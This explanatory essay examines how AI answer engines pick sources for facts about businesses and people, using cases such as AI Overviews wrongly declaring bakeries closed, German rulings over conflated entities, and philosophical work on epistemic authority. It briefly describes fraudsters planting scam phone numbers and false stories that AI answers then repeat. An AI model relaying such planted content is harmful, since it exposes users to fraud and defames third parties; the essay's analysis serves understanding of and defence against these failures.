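# Which sources an AI should trust for facts about a business, person or organisation

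## What the question is and when an answer engine faces it

An answer engine is a system that searches for documents and writes one answer from them. Examples include Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results, and chatbots with web search, such as ChatGPT. People ask them about named entities, meaning particular businesses, people, organisations, products or places. They might ask when a shop shuts, who runs a charity or whether a restaurant is still in business. The documents an engine finds often disagree because different people wrote them at different times and for different reasons. To give one answer, the engine needs a way to decide which source to prefer.

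In July 2026, people who searched for Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, read in an AI Overview that the business would close permanently on July 31, which was false. The owner, Amanda Herrfort, told CTV News that customers had been coming in to ask about a closure, which puzzled her because nobody at the bakery had ever discussed one. On July 18, someone sent her a screenshot of the overview. She said her own website "came up normal" and had nothing about closing.

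The false date almost certainly came from another bakery. CBC's *Owner of Ontario bakery ‘panicked’* (2026) attributed the error to confusion with a bakery of the same name in Illinois, and CTV News found that an Illinois "Anna Mae's" had just announced its closure. Google's statement, as quoted by CTV News, did not mention the Illinois bakery and said that problems can arise where the web lacks high-quality information on a topic. That explanation fits only partly, because the Ontario bakery had an accurate website. However, the site did not deny that the bakery was closing, and a business that is staying open seldom says so. It is also unclear when the mix-up happened. The search may have returned only the Illinois announcement, or the model may have had pages about both bakeries and merged them.

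A bookshop in Willoughby, Ohio, had similar trouble the same summer. Chanel Bush, a co-owner of The Viridian Bookshop, told News 5 Cleveland that Google's summary listed the shop as permanently closed at 4041 Erie Street, when it was open at 4081. She could only speculate about where the wrong number came from. Sales had been dropping for weeks before a customer told her about the summary, and Weitzenkamp (2026), in *Willoughby Bookstore Confronts Google AI Error Claiming It Was Permanently Closed*, reported that some customers never came in. The shop was less than a year old, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop the summary caused.

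### From question to answer

Most answer engines rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software retrieves documents and a language model answers from them. Suppose somebody asks when Alder Lane Bakery, an invented business, closes on Saturday.

The engine might not write an answer at all. Google says in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that overviews appear when its systems have high confidence in the response, and that it has tried to keep them from appearing for "data voids", which are searches for which the web has little good material. Evidently, an overview can still appear for some of these searches, such as one about a village bakery.

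If the engine does search, it first turns the question into search queries. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, may add a rough location based on the user's internet address, and may send narrower queries after the initial results. Google's guide for website owners describes a similar technique, query fan-out, in which the model issues several related queries at once. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, put 80 questions from real users to ChatGPT 20 times each, under two of its quick "Instant" settings. None of the search queries they could observe matched the question as typed.

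The wording of a search query can put a source at a disadvantage before the model reads any pages. A query that omits the town lets in pages about a namesake elsewhere. A query can also limit the search to one website, which decides in advance whose pages the model will read. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a slower setting that often searches in several rounds, limited 25.1% of its queries in the opening round and 54.7% in later rounds to a single website. But Jiang and colleagues saw it search more than once in only 10.8% of its runs on simple factual questions, so for something like a closing time, the opening search usually determined what the model could read.

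The search returns a ranked list of candidate pages. To appear in Google's generated answers, a page has to be in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, the short extract under a link. To be eligible for ChatGPT's results, a website has to allow OpenAI's crawler. Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions for *What Drives AI Citations?*, then replayed the questions to see what the engines retrieved. ChatGPT's own search had found every page it cited. Retrieval explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, and the properties of the pages explained 2.8%. Much of the preference for one page over another therefore arises during retrieval, before the model compares the candidates. The candidates also vary between runs: with GPT-5.5 Instant, 44.5% of the candidate pages for a question turned up in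 only one of Jiang and colleagues' 20 runs. The bakery's website might therefore be a candidate for one customer and missing for the next.

Next the model selects which pages to use and discards most of the candidates. GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved about 23 main pages per run and cited between six and seven. GPT-5.4 Thinking, on a smaller set of questions, retrieved about 74 and cited fewer than eight. Cited pages tended to have longer snippets. Of the cited snippets, 16.9% ran to 500 characters or more, compared with 1.9% of the uncited ones. Jiang and colleagues treat this as an association, not a cause. If length does help, a line of opening hours at the foot of a small website is at a disadvantage against a directory page full of text.

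The model then writes the answer, drawing on what it learned in training as well as the retrieved passages. Chen and Koudas found no supporting page for 46% of the brand mentions in ChatGPT's answers. Google's overviews also work with its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about entities. But an overview can be wrong even when Google's own data is correct. PPC Land (2026), a publication on digital marketing, notes that practitioners have seen wrong phone numbers in overviews of businesses whose Google listings had the right ones.

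The citations come last. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines a citation as a reference to a web address that the platform identifies as supporting the response. The platform can be wrong. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) points out that a link can fail to support the statement it accompanies. Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of search, looks for further supporting pages while it composes the response, so a link may lead to a page that agrees with the claim but did not supply it.

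### Where each kind of source gets its facts

The candidates for a question about a named entity mostly fall into seven kinds.

- The entity writes its own website, from direct knowledge of its affairs.
- A verified listing is a profile on a map or search service that the owner has claimed. The owner supplies some of the facts, but Google also fills its Business Profiles from crawled web pages, licensed data, users' contributions and its own interactions with the business.
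- A public register, such as a register of companies or food licences, holds what the law obliges entities to file and what officials record.
- A news report rests on a reporter's interviews, documents or visits, or else on another outlet's work, as PPC Land's account of Anna Mae's rests on CBC's.
- An aggregator compiles facts about many entities, mostly from other sources. *Understanding Google My Business & Local Search* (2013) reproduces an old notice in which Google told users that its US business listings might come from two data companies, Acxiom and infoUSA.
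- A customer review records what one person met with on one visit.
- A forum post can come from anyone, from experience or hearsay, and its author rarely returns to correct it. Google's guide confirms that forum discussions can feature in its generated answers.

These kinds overlap more than their names suggest. A listing with a verification badge may show opening hours that a passer-by suggested or a data company sold, and a reader can't tell the source from the hours alone.

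### The bakery on Alder Lane

A search for Alder Lane Bakery's Saturday closing time brings back the following.

| Source | Saturday closing time | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery's website | 4 p.m. | None on the page |
| Map listing, claimed by the owner | 3 p.m. | Owner's last edit five months ago |
| Five directory entries | 5 p.m. in all five | None |
| Two customer reviews | Door locked at about 3:20 p.m. | Past six weeks |
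| Forum post | 6 p.m. | Seven years ago |

The owner controls two of these channels, and they conflict. The reviews are consistent with the map listing, but also with the bakery having sold out early on two busy Saturdays. A simple count of the sources favours 5 p.m.

Researchers call such a disagreement a knowledge conflict. In one of the two kinds, retrieved documents contradict each other, as the website and the directories do here. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) trace these conflicts to ambiguous names, outdated documents, and false or misleading information. The problem with the Illinois announcement was an ambiguous name, and the forum post on Alder Lane may be out of date.

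In the other situation, a document contradicts what the model learned in training. Suppose a company replaced its chief executive after the model was trained. The model learned the old name, but a retrieved press release gives the new one. The model should follow the press release here, but following it just as readily would be a mistake if it were a hoax.

Which conflict arises depends partly on how well known the entity is. Chen and Koudas studied one market of large US internet providers and another of small business-software vendors, and the models had almost no information about the brands in the second. They presumably have no more about a neighbourhood bakery. For entities of that size, the conflict is mostly between documents. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested favoured institutional sources, but repetition of a rival claim reversed that preference.

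### One answer instead of a list

A page of ten links lets readers see when sources disagree. Someone looking for the bakery's hours sees 4 p.m. in one result and 5 p.m. in the next, recognises the bakery's own address among them, and can open that site or call. If an answer engine gives only 5 p.m., the reader can't tell that the sources disagreed. Clifton van der Linden, who has researched AI misinformation at McMaster University, described this as a change from "information navigators to narrators", in a remark Gizmodo quoted from the *Globe and Mail*.

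Readers of a summary also open fewer of the pages beneath it. PPC Land reports a randomised field experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users, in which clicks on unpaid results fell by 39.8% when an AI Overview appeared. The experiment is better evidence of a summary's effect than figures from the data firm Datos, which pool all searches. Those figures seem to show the opposite trend, with the share of US desktop searches that ended without a click falling from 24.5% in December to 22.4% in March 2026. PPC Land adds that a search for a restaurant by name is the kind that ends at the summary, since the answer is short and the reader has little reason to go further. AI Overviews have more than 2.5 billion users a month, according to Google documentation cited by PPC Land.

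Errors are also harder to notice and correct than in a directory, where the owner can look up the same entry that customers see. Google doesn't notify a business when an overview describes it wrongly, and Herrfort learned of the error about hers from a screenshot. An owner who repeats the search may get different pages and a correct answer. Herrfort typed a complaint into Google's AI search box, was told the information would be corrected, and later found that it apparently had been. Suing would cost a small bakery more than the error did, though courts have begun to rule on false AI answers.

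Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* tells users to look up important information in more than one place, and OpenAI recommends checking an authoritative source when accuracy matters. This advice doesn't settle which source to trust for the closing time of Alder Lane Bakery. A user could follow Google's advice by checking five directories and still not know which one is right, and people disagree about which source is authoritative.

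### Three positions

One view is that the entity's own word should come first. A bakery decides when it shuts, knows of a change before anyone else, and loses customers if they arrive to find the door locked. Herrfort drew this lesson from her own case, and PPC Land quotes her advice to contact the business directly or go to its actual website or Facebook page. But anyone who applies this rule to every kind of fact must accept a restaurant's account of its own hygiene. The rule also doesn't settle which source to trust when the owner's website and the owner's listing differ, and anyone following it would still trust a website that the owner has stopped maintaining.

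The rival view puts independent sources first, meaning those that the entity neither controls nor pays and that have no stake in how it is described. A reporter or inspector does not share a company's reasons for keeping quiet about a lawsuit or a failed inspection. Outsiders can also catch honest mistakes, such as opening hours the owner forgot to update. But an outsider's information about next Saturday's hours usually comes from the owner, and it may have been relayed several times.

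Others reject any fixed order and rank sources according to the fact in question. They might rely on the owner for the closing time, the register for the legal name of the business, and customers for the length of the queue. This avoids the worst results of both fixed rules, but the engine must first recognise what kind of fact it is dealing with. Some facts are hard to classify. For example, only the owner can decide to close a shop for good, but anyone walking past can see that it has closed.

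## Whose page it is, and which entity it is about

An engine must establish whose word it has before it can favor the owner's or an outsider's. Suppose the page giving 4 p.m. for Alder Lane Bakery belongs to a delivery company that registered a similar web address. The page then isn't an own statement, which is what an entity says about itself through a channel it controls, and the baker may never have seen it. Or suppose the customers who found the door locked had gone to another Alder Lane Bakery two counties away. Their reviews would be honest but about the wrong bakery. A better ranking of sources can't fix either mistake and, if anything, giving more weight to official pages makes a false one more damaging.

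So the engine has to determine who controls the supposedly official page, and whether each document is about this entity or another with a similar name. Computer scientists call the second task entity resolution. It typically fails through conflation, or merging two entities into one. This probably happened to Anna Mae's, and the Illinois announcement may have been entirely true.

### Who controls the page

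Anyone can register an unused domain name without showing a connection to the business it names. To prove control of a domain, its holder adds a code to the domain's settings or to a page on the site, and the service that issued the code checks that it is there. Google requires this before giving website owners access to their search data, and issuers of basic security certificates use a similar check. Passing shows that the applicant can currently change the site but not who the applicant is, so a fraudster with a lookalike domain can pass as easily as the real business.

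Verifying a map or business profile ties a person to a place or a phone line. Google may post a code to the address, call the listed number or ask for a video of the premises. To pass as Alder Lane Bakery at its real address, an impostor would have to intercept the bakery's post or film inside the shop. But the check doesn't cover later changes, and the owner may sell the business or lose the password. A fraudster can also verify an address of his own, such as a rented mailbox, under a name that sounds like a local firm's.

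A company register number is the best of these checks for telling two companies apart, because no two entries in the same register share one. German law requires commercial websites to publish a legal notice with the operator's name, address and any register number. An engine can compare these details with the register, and a match shows that the company exists and that the website names it. But the numbers are public, so an impostor can copy one onto a fake site. Many small businesses also have no number. A sole trader in Britain, for example, doesn't have to register as a company.

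Structured data is code in a web page that labels facts for machines. In schema.org, the common vocabulary for this code, the "sameAs" property lists other pages about the same entity, such as a map profile or a social media account. The website's author writes this list, so on its own it shows only what the author claims. For example, a fake site can list a real bakery's profile. A link from that profile back to the site is much better evidence because somebody with access to the profile had to add it, although one fraudster may have created both the site and the profile.

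Links from independent sources show which website outsiders believe belongs to the entity. If the town council and a local newspaper both link to the same website for Alder Lane Bakery, an impostor running that site would have had to deceive both. But outsiders rarely check a link again after publishing it, and some copy it from a directory.

The checks work best as a chain starting from a record an impostor can't write. Suppose the council's list of licensed food businesses gives the bakery's name and street address. A map profile verified at that address gives a phone number and a website, and the website shows the same number and links back to the profile. A fraudster would have to take over the profile to break this chain. If a page has only the bakery's name and photographs, the engine should treat its ownership as unknown.

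### Fake numbers and fake shops

The *Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that Alex Rivlin had searched for the customer-service number of the cruise line Royal Caribbean. Google's AI Overview gave him a number that led to a fraudster, and he handed over his card details. Fraudsters plant such numbers by posting them next to a company's name on forums, review pages and other sites that accept text from anyone. These posts closely match a search for the company's phone number, sometimes more closely than the company's own contact page does. Calling the number doesn't verify it, because the person who answers will claim to be from Royal Caribbean.

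Map listings have a longer record of abuse. In *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* (2017), Huang, Grundman and colleagues studied more than 100,000 listings that Google had suspended. About two in five were for supposed locksmiths, plumbers and similar trades that come to the customer, so the fraudster needed no shop. In about one in ten, someone had improperly claimed a real business's listing, often that of a hotel or restaurant. The researchers estimated that abusive listings received about 0.5% of local search traffic. That small share leaves out any fakes that Google had missed, and the fakes were concentrated in a few trades.

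Google said it blocked or removed more than 12 million fake business profiles in 2024. The figure covers only the profiles Google caught, so a rise could mean more fraud or better detection. Either way, a profile's presence on a map is weak evidence that the business exists as described. The engine should apply the strictest ownership check to phone numbers and payment details, because a mistake there can cost the user money at once, while a wrong closing time usually leads to a wasted trip.

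### How much a matching name proves

Long before search engines, statisticians merging census and medical records had to work out which records described the same entity. Their standard method comes from Fellegi and Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). For each field, such as name or town, they estimate how often two records agree when they describe the same entity, and how often they agree by chance when they don't. They divide the first figure by the second, and a match on that field multiplies the odds that the records describe the same entity by the result.

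The figures in this example are invented. The country has 20,000 bakeries besides Alder Lane, and a page about a bakery is equally likely to be about any of them, including Alder Lane. Of the pages about Alder Lane, 95% give its name correctly, and one in 10,000 other bakeries has the same name. A matching name therefore multiplies the odds that a page is about Alder Lane by 9,500. Of the pages about Alder Lane, 98% give its town correctly, and one in 1,000 other bakeries is in the same town.

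| What the page shows | Odds that it concerns this bakery |
|---|---|
| A bakery, nothing more | 1 to 20,000 |
| The right name | About 1 to 2 |
| The right name and the right town | About 465 to 1 |
| The right name and a different town | About 1 to 105 |

If only the name on a page matches the small bakery, the page is more likely to be about a different one, because roughly two other bakeries in the country share that name. A name match is even weaker evidence if one of those others is famous and has hundreds of pages. If the town matches too, the page is almost certainly about the right bakery.

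The calculation assumes that the fields are independent, but often they aren't. Two doctors at the same hospital share an employer, a city and a profession, so matching on all three is little more evidence than matching on one. A mismatch can also mislead. The wrong street number in Google's summary of The Viridian Bookshop could be a simple mistake, or it could belong to another shop, and the address alone doesn't show which.

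Language models usually read passages retrieved for a query instead of making this comparison field by field. Those passages may lack a town, a date or even a name. If the user's question supplies the missing name, a model can easily assume the passage is about that entity.

### The Munich publishers

German courts have begun to decide who is responsible for such errors. On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court granted two related publishers an interim injunction against Google (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). One publisher has 12 imprints and an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The other, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond.

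On January 20, a search for the shop's name and *Betrugsmasche* (German for "scam"), a word Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". It described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and listed subscription traps, frequent changes of name and web address, and paid digital content that customers never received. It also gave advice for victims. Six days later, a second overview added invoices for directory entries and "Premium Gold" packages, based on phone calls that never took place.

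The overviews associated the publishers by name with other companies, but the publishers swore they had no connection with those companies. The first source cited was a law firm's warning about a different business, which didn't mention the publishers. The court found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers to the other companies. The model had evidently retrieved a document about one company and used its contents in an answer about another.

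The publishers complained on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the email address they had used, so they complained again through its online form. On February 10 a search still returned much the same text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. By then or soon after, other overviews had begun to warn users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google attributed the change to machine learning. The warning suggests that the system could distinguish between the companies, but hadn't done so reliably.

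Google argued that it was running a search engine, which automatically displays what others have written, and that it was liable only if somebody alerted it to an obvious violation. It said users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. It also presented reviews and forum posts in which customers complained about the publishers, citing problems such as undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and name changes. These complaints gave Google a better defence on some of the accusations than on the claim that the publishers were linked to other companies.

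The court held Google directly liable because it regarded the overview as Google's own statement. Google's model had weighed the results and written an answer in its own words and structure. More importantly, the answer contained claims that appeared in none of the search results. The German Federal Court of Justice has limited the liability of search engines partly because they can't investigate every page they list. The Munich judges thought this reasoning didn't apply to an overview, since Google could at least compare its text with the linked pages. They also reasoned that the publishers would have nobody to hold responsible for the connection if Google wasn't liable, since neither the law firm nor any other linked site had made it.

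The judges compared the overview and its links to a newspaper's front page and the articles inside. A publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if a reader could learn the truth from the article. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

The judgment doesn't establish that every accusation was false. The court treated the connection to the other companies as untrue because the publishers had submitted a sworn statement and Google had offered nothing substantial against it. For damaging claims, such as the claim that the publishers ignored customers' letters, German law put the burden of proof on Google, and a few reviews by unknown users weren't enough. The court refused two of the publishers' requests. One concerned an alleged collaboration with a debt collector. The judges didn't consider that claim damaging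 enough to shift the burden to Google, and the publishers' sworn statement hadn't addressed it. The other request concerned a sentence that appeared in neither overview. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The court thought the engine could compare its claims with the passages it retrieved, which is the most useful point for an engine's designers. Before writing that a company is linked to a fraud, the engine can look for a retrieved passage that names both and states the link. This would have stopped the worst of the Munich claims, but it wouldn't catch a page that makes the same mistake or distinguish between two companies with identical names.

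### Google's reply and the appeal

Google first said it was reviewing the decision, which it called "not yet final". In a statement added on June 11 to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), it said that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate and that they reflect information already on the web. The second claim doesn't address the court's main finding, that the connection appeared on none of the linked pages. The next day Google announced an appeal and, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026), said the case was about "specific and narrow errors". The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* notes that Google didn't explain what distinguishes this answer from overviews in general.

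In mid-June, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the case as on appeal, and German lawyers who discussed the ruling in October mentioned no decision by a higher court. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, a policy tracker entry, lists the injunction as in force. The injunction remains a preliminary ruling by a regional court.

Two other German courts have rejected claims over AI answers, but neither case was about a mix-up between two entities. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court dismissed an application by plastic surgeons because it found the AI overview they objected to "ultimately not false" when read in full. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges accepted that Google could be liable for an incorrect overview. In LG Berlin II (2026), which concerned AI answers about imitation perfumes, the trade mark and competition claims failed,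 according to kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II*.

### The doctor in Aachen

The Aachen Regional Court issued the second German ruling on such a mix-up on September 24, 2026, in case 8 O 268/26. The applicant was a doctor who had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital until June. In August, a colleague pointed out the answer Google's AI Mode gave to a search for his name with the word *Freistellung* (release from duties). According to Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, the answer was that the doctor had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his post, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and accepted a six-figure settlement. None of this was true of him. The events apparently concerned another former senior employee of the same hospital, and the linked newspaper articles didn't name the doctor.

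The case shows that conflation doesn't require similar names. The two men shared an employer and a senior position, and the search supplied a name. German newspapers often leave out the names of people convicted of crimes. If these articles did so, the model may have used the only name it had.

The doctor wrote to Google on the day he learned of the answer, but Google refused to act, and a lawyer's letter in September didn't change its position. According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, the court relied expressly on the Munich judgment and applied its reasoning to AI Mode. The judges also gave weight to the two warnings. The ruling extends the Munich approach to a second product and to a private individual. It adds little support on the law because, as Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?* notes, the court issued the order without hearing Google. The firm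 expects the same reasoning to protect companies, but the court didn't decide that point.

The Aachen judges also wrote that Google would have found the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. This test is weaker than the comparison with sources proposed in Munich, because a model that accepts any firm objection would also let a person who had been convicted erase a true report. The objection should prompt a new search for a document that names the convicted person or rules the doctor out.

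### Hard cases

A franchise branch and its parent share a name, a logo and often a website, but they are separate businesses. The parent controls the domain, while the person who runs the branch sets its opening hours within the terms of the contract. A branch page on the parent's site is therefore an official source for the brand but may be a second-hand source for the hours. The branch's legal name will usually differ from the sign above the door, so a mismatch with the company register doesn't prove fraud. An engine should record two entities and the relation between them, and avoid passing facts from one to the other. For example, a failed hygiene inspection in one branch shouldn't appear in an answer about the chain. The Munich court similarly distinguished the parent publisher from its subsidiary. It barred the claim about invoices after phone calls only for the parent, because the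 overview with that claim had named only the parent's shop.

A renamed company poses the reverse problem, since two names belong to one entity. A register number usually connects them. A British company keeps its number when it changes its name, and so does a German one unless it moves to the district of another register court. Without the number, an engine may treat the old name as a separate, defunct business, or miss a lawsuit filed under it. The date of the change matters too, because an unrelated business can later take the old name. A change of name is not in itself a sign of dishonesty, though frequent changes were among the accusations against the Munich publishers.

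A lapsed domain is harder to detect. Suppose the baker forgets to renew alderlanebakery.com and a stranger buys it. The stranger can now pass any test of who controls the domain. The council's old link still leads there, and so will the baker's verified map profile until somebody edits it. The public registration record may show a new creation date, but not if the buyer acquired the domain before the registry deleted it. A sudden change of subject, phone number or legal notice between archived copies and the current page is a better clue. An engine that finds such a change should attribute only the pages from before it to the baker, and the later ones to the stranger.

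A new business that no independent source mentions may fail most of these checks through no fault of its own. Its website and profile may agree, but no outside source has confirmed either. Forrester, a columnist on search marketing, argues in *When AI Has Nothing On Your Company, It Describes Someone Else* (2026) that a model is liable to substitute another firm in this situation. Other people can also deliberately plant false information about the business. In an experiment with an invented brand, several models repeated false stories that the experimenters had planted on other sites. If a new bakery's website states a closing time, the engine should give that time and attribute it to the website. Before sending a customer's deposit to the bakery, it should look for a licence, a verified address or some other sign that the shop exists.

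## What an entity's own word can settle

After an engine identifies a website as Alder Lane Bakery's, it has to determine which of the site's claims to accept on the baker's word alone. One page might give a closing time, a founding year, an assurance about allergens and a top hygiene rating. The baker sets the closing time. She probably knows the founding year, though she may have it from someone else. She has a commercial reason to sound confident about allergens. The hygiene rating is decided by an inspector.

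### Four classes of fact

Facts about an entity fall roughly into four classes, according to who settles them and who has reason to get them wrong.

- Declared facts are those that the entity makes true by announcing them. Examples are a shop's return policy, its regular opening hours and the official name of a product.
- Insider facts are those that the entity doesn't decide but is best placed to know, such as when it was founded or how many people it employs.
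- Sensitive facts are those that the entity knows but has a motive to misstate. Examples are whether a product has injured anyone and who caused a dispute with a supplier.
- External facts are those that others determine. A council grants a food licence, a court finds that a company broke a contract, and customers experience the service.

The same words can refer to facts of different classes. A business declares its trading name, but the company register determines its legal name. A shop can announce that it accepts no returns, but in the European Union most people who buy online can still withdraw from the purchase within 14 days. A company's headcount is ordinarily an insider fact, but it becomes a sensitive one when the company is hiding redundancies or trying to attract investors.

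What an entity's own word can settle also depends on what the user asks. The baker can settle when the bakery closes on Saturdays, because she sets the schedule. But if the user asks, "Can I buy bread there at 3:45 this Saturday?", the answer also depends on whether she keeps to the schedule and whether any bread is left.

### The case for taking the owner's word

The argument for trusting an entity on declared facts starts from its power to settle them. Suppose a baker can set her closing time by announcing it, the time on her website is her current announcement, and she keeps to it. Then a customer who relies on the website will find the bakery open.

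The argument for trusting an entity on insider facts needs different premises, because announcing a founding date doesn't make it true. The entity has to know the fact better than any other available source does, have no strong reason to misstate it, and have stated it carefully, using words as readers will understand them. These premises may not hold in four cases.

Some businesses don't keep their posted hours. Alder Lane's website gives its closing time as 4 p.m., but two customers found the door locked at about 3:20. If the baker often goes home early, the website is still right about the schedule but is a poor guide to when the shop is open. Customers can't correct her about the schedule, but they are better witnesses than she is to whether she keeps it. Two visits are weak evidence of a habit, so an engine could give the posted time and add what the customers found.

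Suppose the bakery advertises a cake for £20, but the checkout page adds a compulsory £4 packing fee. The baker declared both figures, so an engine can't choose between them by deferring to her. English contract law normally treats an advertised price as an invitation to make an offer, which the shop can decline, although consumer law may penalise a misleading advertisement. The customer still pays £24, so an engine asked what the cake costs should give that figure if it can see the checkout page.

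An owner may embellish the history of a business. Suppose a bakery's website says "a family bakery since 1921", but the company register dates the company to 2009. The baker has no first-hand knowledge of 1921 and may have got the date from the people who sold her the shop. She also has a reason to exaggerate, since a long history attracts customers. But the register doesn't disprove her claim, because it only shows when the company was formed, and people can sell bread for decades without forming a company. The premises might also have been a bakery since 1921 without belonging to the same family throughout. An AI can give both dates and explain what each one marks, instead of choosing between them.

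People's statements about their own age are secondhand, because they know their date of birth from parents and documents. An official who recorded the birth within weeks was closer to the event. If an actor's website gives 1986 as their birth year and the birth register gives 1982, the register is probably right, especially since actors can lose parts by seeming too old. This assumes that the entry is for the same person, which is uncertain with a common name, and that the birth was registered promptly. In some countries, families register births years late.

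### Does the owner's word replace other evidence?

Even when an engine should believe the baker, it's unclear how it should treat directories and reviews that contradict her. Philosophers have argued over the equivalent question about experts. Some hold that an expert's word replaces a person's other reasons for belief, and others hold that it is one more piece of evidence, however strong.

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that when an authority believes something in her field, that fact replaces a layperson's other reasons for and against believing it. She calls this pre-emption, and adapted the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who had applied it to political authority. For example, a driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without weighing the law against being in a hurry.

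Zagzebski gives two ways to justify treating someone as an authority. A person may conscientiously judge that believing the authority is more likely to lead to true beliefs and avoid false ones than working the matter out alone. Or the person may judge that a belief taken from the authority is more likely to survive later reflection. She allows that an object, such as a satellite navigation system, can be an authority. A review of her 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*, lists a further condition called content-independence, which means that if the authority had believed the opposite, the layperson would have had reason to believe that instead. A shop's closing time fits this condition well, because if the baker had announced 3 p.m., customers should have believed it.

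The main argument for pre-emption concerns track records. Suppose I am wrong more often than some authority, so I give its view extra weight against mine. I then make mistakes at its rate when I end up agreeing with it, but still at my own higher rate when I don't. Raz concluded that I can match the authority only by following it every time. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time, but people tend to guess green on about 75% of the trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

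Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects both the view and the argument. She compares experts to expert witnesses, who advise jurors without dictating the verdict, and thinks their word should always be weighed with the other evidence. She points out that someone could follow an authority every time without setting other reasons aside, because the authority's word could outweigh them, with the same results. And one can do better than the rats by following the authority except when its claim is highly doubtful. To recognise those exceptions, a person needs the background evidence that pre-emption excludes.

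Her other objections also apply to answer engines. Suppose the baker mistypes her closing time as 4 a.m. An engine that ignores everything except her website will send people to a closed shop. Zagzebski replies to cases like this that an absurd claim can destroy the authority itself. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, the patient should stop regarding that doctor as a guide to health. But the patient recognises the absurdity by comparing the prescription with what he already knows, and Lackey says that this is just weighing. Grundmann defends pre-emption against this objection in *Preemptive Authority* (2021). He argues that laypeople can always use reasons from outside the expert's field to judge whether someone is still an authority. That could let the engine catch the typing error, since knowing that bakeries rarely sell bread at 4 a.m. takes no inside knowledge of Alder Lane.

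Pre-emption works less well when two authorities contradict each other, because it doesn't allow weighing one's word against the other's. Relying on one authority for a long time is also risky, because someone who later rejects it may find that they never collected any other evidence. An engine that discarded reviews and directories would have nothing else to use if it learned that the baker had abandoned her website years ago.

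Arnon Keren accepts pre-emption but raises another objection to the track-record argument. A person who disagrees with an expert can suspend judgement, which gives up the chance of a true belief but avoids a false one. Zagzebski replies that the expert can also declare a question open, and the layperson should then suspend judgement too. This reply works for a careful doctor but helps much less with a business's website, where nobody writes that the hours are uncertain.

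Lackey argued in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that nobody should believe pre-emptively, and in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) she extended her criticism to modified versions of pre-emption. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) considers what duties people might still owe to those who know better if pre-emption is false.

### Which view suits which fact

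Declared facts suit Zagzebski's view best because of a distinction Keren draws. Practical authorities tell people what to do and can create new reasons, while epistemic authorities tell people what is true and can only pass on their existing reasons. When the baker sets her hours, she is more like a lawmaker than a doctor, because there is no earlier fact about the schedule for her to report. Five directories that give 5 p.m. can't override her decision, but they can be evidence about whether the website shows her current hours, and the engine has to weigh that evidence before it defers.

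Lackey's view is the better guide for insider facts. An AI should weigh the baker's statement that she employs 12 people against other evidence. Her statement should usually outweigh a directory's figure, but payroll records or audited accounts could still show that she is wrong.

Sometimes the engine knows something that the baker didn't know, or hadn't taken into account, when she wrote the page. Suppose a newspaper reports that her second shop closed last week. The engine should then estimate what she would say about her staff if she took the closure into account. Let H be the claim that she employs at least ten people, E the news of the closure, and B(H) her confidence in H. Plain deference would set the engine's probability for H to B(H), but it is better to set it to B(H | E), her confidence in H given the closure.

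On sensitive facts, an entity can be at most an advisor, and its advice is more useful if it comes with reasons that others can check. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient he has cancer solely because a colleague told her so. The diagnosis is correct, but she can't answer questions about it, and Lackey thinks experts should be able to answer questions about what they assert. A manufacturer's bare assurance that a toy is safe has a similar defect. If the manufacturer publishes the test report, readers can see which laboratory did the work and what it tested, so they don't have to rely on the manufacturer's word alone. In its guidelines, Google similarly tells its human raters to look beyond a website's own account when they judge its reputation.

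Neither view gives an entity authority over external facts. The baker's claim to have a top hygiene rating is useful mainly for identifying which record the engine should look up. If the engine can't find the record, it should attribute the claim to her. Her word does settle her own side of a matter, for example that she is appealing against the rating or disputes a customer's account.

### Wikipedia's rule

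Wikipedia's editors face much the same problem and have a written rule for it. As worded in April 2024, Wikipedia's verifiability policy generally rejects self-published material such as personal websites and social media posts. It makes an exception for what people and organisations publish about themselves, on these conditions:

- the material isn't unduly self-serving and makes no exceptional claim;
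- it makes no claims about third parties;
- any events it describes have a direct connection to its author;
- nobody has good reason to doubt that it is authentic;
- the article draws mainly on other sources.

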